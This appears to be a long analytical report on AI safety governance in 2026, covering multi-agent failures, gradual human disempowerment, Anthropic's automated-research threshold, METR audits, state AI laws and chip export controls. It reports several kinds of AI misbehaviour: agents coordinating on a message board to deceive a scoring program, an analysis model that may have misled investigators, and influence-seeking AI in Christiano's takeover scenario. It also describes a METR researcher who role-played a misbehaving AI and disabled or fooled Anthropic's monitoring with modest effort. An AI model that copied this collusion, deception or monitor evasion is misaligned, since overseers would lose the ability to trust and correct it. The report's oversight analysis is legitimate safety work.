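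The incident also shows that a safety test can end up testing something other than what its designers intended. OpenAI meant to test agents separately, but some of them formed a group. Observing one agent in true isolation might have revealed its willingness to cheat, but not the division of labor that made the attack possible.

This case doesn't show that agents from competing companies would behave the same way. All of these agents belonged to one lab, faced the same scoring program and had the same reason to deceive it. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. Agents working for rival firms would usually have different goals and might have less reason to help one another.

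An incident across several companies might also be harder to reconstruct. OpenAI was able to give the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If five companies had owned the agents, each might have held only a fifth of the record and had reasons not to share it.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other roughly 5% of the agents, to do most of the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

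### When diversity helps

Using another company's model for the analysis would have removed one reason for doubt, since that model would not have been reviewing copies of itself. The same applies to routine monitoring. If a monitor misses one attack in ten, a second monitor with independent errors reduces the share that gets past both to one in a hundred. A second copy of the first monitor may barely reduce that share. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a plan for layered defenses that relies on their failures being largely uncorrelated.

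Competition could strengthen such checks. A company has little to gain from hiding a rival's mistakes, and its customers may want proof that another firm's agents are safe to deal with. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews between copies of the same model helped little, but they did not test reviewers from a different lab. It is unclear whether rivals' models would do better. The programmers in that study failed partly because of how the team divided responsibility, and a different model could fail in the same way.

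Mixing people with agents can also avoid some of the crowding that identical agents cause. In the road experiment, mixed groups had a lower total travel time than agent-only groups. The benefits were uneven, though. In one set of mixed groups with a high share of agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also argues that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable model, because overseers can watch what the agents send each other, while a single model's reasoning is hidden inside it. This is plausible where somebody controls the channels and keeps good records. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left tens of thousands of readable messages, but in a place OpenAI had never intended for communication.

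Models from different companies are also less different than the number of companies suggests. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, as US agencies allege, Kimi may share some of Claude's blind spots and be a less independent check on it than a rival's model would otherwise be. Distillation narrows the gap in ability between labs, but it may also reduce the differences that make their models useful for checking one another.

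How much diversity helps depends on how much harm one flawed system can do. Suppose ten equally popular models each have an independent 5% chance of a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one has it is about 40%, compared with 5% if everyone uses the same model. On average, the same share of users is affected either way, but with ten models, everyone is very unlikely to be affected at once. Diversity therefore helps if the other systems can contain the damage, as they might when one company's trading agents malfunction, but it increases the danger if a single flawed system could cause a catastrophe by itself.

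## How competition could erode human control without a takeover

People could lose control even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none tries to seize power. Companies and governments might hand AI one decision after another because it was faster or cheaper, until people could no longer change the overall direction. This would not require anything to malfunction, unlike failures caused by flaws in groups of agents.

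*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only when they have lost both their practical influence over important decisions and any realistic way of getting it back. They might still vote and sit on company boards even then. Handing work to AI is not in itself a loss of control, since a company that lets software run its payroll can go back to using accountants.

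### Three accounts of how it could happen

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A police force can try many ways of lowering the number of reported crimes and keep whatever works, but it is much harder to measure whether it has prevented crime. AI that learns by trial and error would widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, so the police might lower the figures by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would correct the worst cases for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them, and they would hand that job to AI as well. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

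Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have a good reason to score well. They would behave well until society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said people might be unable to turn back after delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get it done and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

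Christiano says both endings could happen if developers fail to make AI try to do what they want. He adds that if progress is very fast, much the same problems could arise inside one lab instead of across the world.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch emphasizes the market more. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which several companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it decide faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software, so recursive improvement now takes place across this "production web". Workers leave with generous payments, and goods become so cheap that regulators can't show any harm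 to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying to keep up. In the second retelling, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time because it doesn't depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea and comments as tkgilbert, explains that market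 structure, such as monopolies, regulation and unions, matters more here than what any one firm does.

Critch's story relies on misalignment more than it first appears to. In the story, training has given the companies goals that nobody fully understands. A board's AI keeps it content while the drinking water runs out, so the board is not getting what it wants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. In a milder scenario, people grow richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a more extreme one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

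### The premises of gradual disempowerment

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues comes down to four premises.

1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often respond to them less. Even ideas have needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out.
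2. **AI reduces this need.** Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. AI may be able to do the new tasks too. Firms and workers may also stop investing in human skills before AI has fully replaced them. David Duvenaud, who worked on the paper, told 80,000 Hours that investors would ask why they should fund education that earns less than machines do.
3. **Those who keep people involved fall behind.** Companies with strict human oversight lose business to companies without it, and governments face similar pressure from military rivals.
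4. **The economy, the state and culture weaken one another's protections.** Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising for more of it. If the government taxes AI and supports everyone else, it protects their incomes, but it also gains power over people whose taxes it no longer needs.

The fourth premise is a response to the hope that voters would use the state to correct the market. It shows that this could fail, but not that it usually would. Governments have also used taxes and regulation to limit the power of large companies.

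### A lender that keeps its reviewers

Suppose two companies lend money to small businesses. At one, a person reviews each loan the AI recommends approving, which takes two days and costs $40. At the other, the AI approves loans within a minute without human review.

Suppose the AI wrongly approves 2% of loans, each mistake costs the lender $500, and a human reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Review then saves the lender 1% of $500, or $5 a loan, but costs $40 a loan. A company that keeps human review has to charge more and keep its customers waiting. It could lose most of them even if its owner would much rather have people make these decisions.

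The result changes if lenders have to pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose each bad loan also costs other people $4,500, for example because the borrower goes bankrupt owing money to suppliers. Review now prevents $50 of harm per loan, which is more than the review costs. If the law made both lenders liable for the full $5,000 per bad loan, both would have a reason to keep their reviewers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a whole economy with this problem. Firms keep the gains from automation and leave others to bear the risk of rare disasters, while a shrinking group of people takes responsibility for more results than it can check.

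But liability might not protect the reviewers' jobs for long. If better AI cuts the error rate to 0.2%, review prevents only $5 of harm per loan, and even a fully liable lender would drop it. This would mostly be an improvement, with fewer bad loans at a lower cost. But a reviewer could also refuse to apply an unjust policy or tell a journalist about it, and the lender doesn't count that when deciding whether to keep human review. Many such acts add up to the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues think people would lose.

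A few years later, the lender may have nobody left who knows how to review a loan. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests using AI to create practice cases so that people can still gain experience once entry-level jobs are gone.

### Owners and voters

The best-developed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson, who also worked on the innovation-network model, agrees that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own capital. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can let AI make every decision and still collect the profit. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax away more than half of those wages. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality between people rather than a loss of power by everyone.

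A simple calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose some firms reinvest 99% of their profits, while others reinvest 95% and spend the rest on people. If both groups earn the same return, then by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, so its size relative to the first has fallen by less than a third. But if human review halves a firm's growth rate, the firm grows only 100-fold in that time. Competition therefore puts much less pressure on people's incomes than on their role in decisions.

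Owning capital may not be enough to keep power, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own little would have to rely on their votes, and a government that needed neither their work nor their taxes would lose less by taking those votes away. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that powerful people would then have a reason to break the social contract, and that the vast majority would lose out.

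Davidson accepts this danger but doubts that the people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would also lose control. If AI systems are aligned, he thinks their losing control is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. For most people, though, it would make little difference whether control had passed to machines or to a few dozen other people. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance in 2024 that humanity would gradually hand over control after general AI arrives and die out as a result. Neither Davidson's estimate nor Critch's comes from a model.

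### Would aligned assistants warn their users?

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that leaders could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power. They would have strong reasons to listen and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He also thinks that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could give people more effective control, because the AI might be more competent and less selfish than human officials.

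This is a strong reply to stories in which powerful people fail to notice what is happening. It helps less when they notice but can't trust their rivals to slow down too. An assistant that works for a bank also protects the bank's interests, so borrowers would need their own. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest giving people AI representatives.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. This recursive improvement would favor human control, but it depends on AI being good at research whose results are hard to check. If the systems were too misaligned to make progress, the danger would be closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

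Davidson tries to make the strongest case that everyone could lose power by imagining a world where about 20 leading AI companies compete and hundreds of other companies adapt the leaders' models. In this scenario, most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and the minority who insist on honest ones gradually fall behind.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what users prefer. The study used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more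 approval than average. These riskier conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who submitted ratings.

Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what people did next. Their findings are evidence against the assumption that customers will reliably choose assistants that protect their long-term interests, but they don't show that leaders would ignore a clear warning about losing power.

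### Law, property and resistance

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AI's values and more about whether it obeys the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their neighbors to respect their property. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that enforcing contracts between generations would be easier and safer than trying to prove AI will always have good values.

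A commenter there objected that property is only a social convention. Hanson expects it to last because robots would need it too, and attacking human property might make their own less secure. This protection would weaken if AI systems could change property law for humans while keeping it for one another. Societies have often denied property rights to some groups without abolishing property.

Hanson's retirees would also have little say in how the world develops. He finds this acceptable as long as they live well, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer. So part of their disagreement is about what people should want, which economic evidence can't settle.

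In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal change in the same spirit, which would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that current law traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. With these rights, both sides would gain from many small trades and have something to lose from a conflict. Their model covers AI with interests of its own. For obedient AI, the proposal could make matters worse, because Davidson's argument about human owners is strongest when AI owns nothing.

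The law can also restrain competition directly. If every lender has to use human reviewers, no lender loses customers by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps, because companies would look for ways around them and other countries might not adopt them. Their argument is more convincing for weapons and software, which compete across borders, than for local services such as schools or courts. Davidson considers international agreement fairly realistic because only a few states lead in AI and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

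The philosopher Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People form movements, go on strike and elect new governments, and they may do so because of what they expect from AI, long before it happens. In the same way, a bank can collapse because its customers believe it will. Local opposition has already stopped some American data center projects.

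Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and explain why companies might overcome it. When people resist probably matters more than whether they resist, since a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better. But this is true only if the warning signs appear while people still have this kind of leverage.

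### What would count as evidence

Useful delegation is hard to tell from a loss of influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that research still lacks a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, but each could be misleading.

| Indicator | What a change could show | Why it could mislead |
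|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of GDP | Companies need workers less | People may still own and direct the companies |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | People have less say in business | A person may sign off on a decision without really reviewing it |
| Money that AI spends without supervision | AI has more economic power | Most of it may go on routine purchases |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | People have less influence on culture | People may still choose what to watch and read |
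| Complexity of new laws | Citizens can no longer follow what the state does | Laws were complex before AI |

A more direct test is whether people can still overrule the AI. If reviewers approve 99.9% of its decisions, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. A company could find out which by planting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also run a department without AI for a week to see whether staff can still do the work. Repeating these tests every year would show whether people were losing the ability to take decisions back, which matters more than how many they have delegated.

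Sharma and colleagues studied individual users, so their results provide little evidence about who controls companies or governments. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who worked on both papers, link the two by suggesting that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI distorts their judgment, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody really holds, though the study did not test this.

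Few figures exist on who makes decisions inside institutions. One comes from Anthropic's internal review, which found that the share of research tasks led by Claude rose from zero to about a quarter in seven months. The figure doesn't show whether people could take those tasks back without falling behind other labs.

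## Safeguards that act on the leading labs

A lab that takes research tasks back from its AI risks falling behind its rivals. One answer is to set limits for all the leading labs. In 2026, companies and governments adopted or proposed several safeguards aimed at these labs. Some are a single company's promises about its own conduct, while others would bind every large developer by law. All of them assume that most improvement happens in a few organizations that people can watch and, if necessary, slow down.

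### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Progress counts as dramatic only if it is twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the company's research. It must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic can apply the test to both expected and observed progress.

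Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year, computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Two years' progress is then an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year, which would ordinarily take three years.

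Anthropic has revised the definition more than once. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was much faster than it would be without AI, because AI might only be making up for a slowdown that has other causes. This makes sense for detecting a runaway process, but it also means that a lab could come to depend heavily on AI for its progress without crossing the threshold.

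### How Anthropic came to declare that it had met the threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments and how to respond to them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

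METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had crossed the threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so it regarded the threshold as an early warning rather than a sign of immediate danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Cotra concluded from METR's later measurements that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

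Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its view changed over three versions of its prospectus. On October 26 it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of this. According to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, that model probably does not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements can both be true because the prospectus refers to the company's overall pace rather than to a single model.

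Companies have good reason to rely on forecasts, because benchmark scores show how well past research went, and a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts. METR lists them among the evidence it couldn't describe because of Anthropic's redactions, and according to Zinner, Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

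### What happens after the threshold

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or by other AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report the results publicly.

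Anthropic had already met a related goal, which was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic judged in October that it did, almost three months ahead of schedule. But the goal was about safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, so meeting it makes misuse by customers harder and does little to control how AI builds its successors.

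Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model beyond the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make the same strong argument. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

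Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several labs are within months of one another and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its managers.

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had promised to stop training any model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

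Anthropic's argument is strongest if improvement is spread across several labs, since one company's pause then does little to slow the rest. But in a competitive industry, a promise to pause that lapses whenever a rival is close will rarely bind anyone, so the policy can provide only limited safety by itself.

Other labs set their own thresholds. FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind lists its two thresholds for automated AI research as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon, and estimates a chance of about 30% that the company will report crossing one by late 2027. Because the companies use different definitions, a warning from one lab is weak evidence of how close the others are.

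### Assessing a developer and its internal models

A developer can greatly speed up its research without a model that can do it alone. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But METR also assessed Anthropic as a whole and found that its progress had roughly doubled. A test of one model would miss this speedup, which comes from many models working with people, data and a large supply of chips.

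METR had raised this problem months earlier, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other complaints, it said Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Testing models only before release also comes too late for models that a lab first uses internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed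 publicly. The 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination, so a slow decision delays the analysis.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable models.

An inspector can also test whether a company would notice such an agent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. This is reassuring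 only as long as models plan in a form that monitors can read.

The terms of these inspections matter as much as the access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. The company could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. For the larger assessment of research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

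Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a report covers a model beyond the research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of any report, though that review may stay private. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

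Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That may well be right, since a rival would want to know which uses of AI save the most research time. Publishing the evidence would let the public judge the risk, but it could also help improvement spread to other firms. A government inspector bound by confidentiality could examine the evidence without publishing it, which is one of the better arguments for legal powers in place of voluntary agreements.

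### Proposals to slow every leading lab

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The tools are meant to make a slowdown possible, but the letter sets no date or capability level for one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access that employees have, that democratic governments work with the industry to manage the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first of these and has since begun working with such evaluators.

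*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined a law with five parts. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept evaluators on their premises. The law would also set speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement and create a way to pace the most advanced AI more generally. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

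Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. The lab would presumably go on working with its older model during that time, so the cost depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets the lab back by

w × (1 − 1/s)

For a 90-day wait, this comes to 15 days if the new model speeds up research by 20%, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The wait therefore slows research only a little when the feedback loop is weak and a lot when it is strong, as a safeguard against runaway improvement should.

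The rule would also set a minimum time for each cycle of the loop. According to Ord's analysis, this would rule out infinite growth by a particular date within a lab that obeyed the rule, though progress could still be extremely fast. The rule's weakness is that it applies only to "much stronger" models, so a lab that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait, unless the rule added the steps together.

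### The White House accord and the state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Nvidia's participation extends the accord to a chip supplier as well as the labs that train models. Since the accord has no legal force, an auditor who finds a serious problem will have to rely on the company or public pressure to get it fixed.

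Three states have made some duties compulsory, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require advanced AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation.

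Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require this.

These duties mostly provide information. An incident report is useful after a failure, and a published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. Neither slows a research loop that is working as the company intended. An annual audit is also slow compared with the current pace of research at Anthropic.

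### Regulatory capture or not enough regulation

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary in The Patriot Post, also asks who would benefit most from the rules. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

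The suspicion has some basis, because audits and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million a year, but only about 0.03% at Anthropic, which was recently earning $65 billion a year. A waiting period that applied equally to all labs would also leave them in roughly the same order.

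Exempting smaller companies, as New York's law does, largely answers this objection. But it also means those companies can keep improving AI without oversight. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both those who fear capture and those who fear evasion, because raising the size limit for exemption reduces the first risk and increases the second.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that different rules in each state are costly and confusing, and that a federal law would help only if it replaced them. A single standard would be simpler for labs that sell the same models everywhere, but it would be safer only if it were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

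Other critics think the measures are too weak. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticized Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of AI research, and that it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. On this reading, Anthropic will go no further than embedded evaluators unless the rest of the industry has to slow down too.

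The charges that Anthropic is racing and that it seeks regulatory capture can both be partly true. A company may sincerely want rules that slow everyone while doing all it can to win in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the industry's safety practices but also accelerates the field. His September and November proposals are more credible than a promise to slow down unilaterally, because they don't require Anthropic to act against its own business plan. However, they depend on Congress, and none has become federal law.

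Anthropic has taken one costly step on its own. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This should reduce misuse and distillation. But the pause alone doesn't stop the company from using the models for research, so it could also concentrate improvement in one lab without slowing that improvement much.

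### When improvement moves outside the labs

A delay at one lab slows the industry less than it slows that lab. In the starting case of the catch-up model, if the leader stopped completely for 90 days, its lead would shrink from 7 points to about 4, while the follower would slow by only about a tenth because the leader produced no new gains to copy. The follower might be less careful, so the delay could put a slightly slower and considerably less safe lab in the lead.

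Anthropic's threshold has a different gap. The policy excludes acceleration that comes from more computing power, because that isn't a sign of automated research inside the company. Suppose AI helped chip makers double the pace at which chips improve, and Anthropic's models then improved faster because the company could buy better chips. AI would have sped up AI progress, but the policy would exclude the gain because it came from computing power. In Davidson and colleagues' growth model, hardware research has the largest effect on acceleration, so the threshold could miss the strongest part of a distributed loop.

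An evaluator inside one company has a similarly limited view. They could learn how Anthropic uses Claude, but not what a customer builds with the answers or how a foreign lab trains on them. Assessing every important firm would also take many more inspectors. METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, so one team of the same size would need more than a year to examine the six companies in the White House accord in turn, and its first findings would be badly out of date by the end.

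Safeguards that apply only to companies above a certain size can miss smaller ones that contribute to AI progress. Ten firms with $100 million in revenue each would all fall below New York's revenue threshold, even if together they improved the chip designs, training data and coding tools that every large lab uses. A well-funded startup can also do important research before it earns anything. A threshold based on spending on computing power would catch more of these startups, but it would still miss a small supplier whose invention speeds up everyone's work.

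Lab-level rules could still be enough if research inside the largest labs produces most of the acceleration and everyone close to the lead has to follow the same rules. Both conditions are at least partly true today. Followers copy so much from the leaders that slowing all the leaders together would slow the followers too. Inspecting a leading model also protects the many companies that build products on it.

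The leading labs are three months or more ahead of open models, so rules could make them all wait 90 days once to test a new model properly without losing their place. A permanent speed limit would eventually use up their lead unless the followers slowed down as well. If each wait set the leaders back by 30 days, a six-month lead would be gone after six generations of models.

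## Safeguards that act on chips, released models and markets

Slowing the followers as well requires safeguards that reach companies inspectors will never visit. Almost all of these companies need advanced chips, many build on released models, and their agents increasingly deal with agents from other firms. Governments already restrict chips, but most safeguards for released models and markets of agents have not been put into practice.

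### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Leading labs need chips to train their models, rivals need them to catch up, and startups need them to run the agents that design their products. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why governments can control chips more easily than algorithms or data. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, but algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy them. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps in making advanced chips.

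That last point matters most for distributed improvement because, in growth models, chip research has the largest effect on acceleration. Hundreds of startups might use AI to design chips, but most would need the same few factories to make them.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) adds that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. He notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can run on a small cluster. Limits on chips are therefore much better at stopping someone from training a model than from using one.

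### The US rule on remote access and its effect on Moonshot

From 2009, the US government held that renting out computing power did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on November 19, 2026.

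Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Data centers that work together as one system count as one. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need a license, unless they are for American companies.

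Data centers that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so the full effect is not yet visible. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers, chip factories and exporters must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

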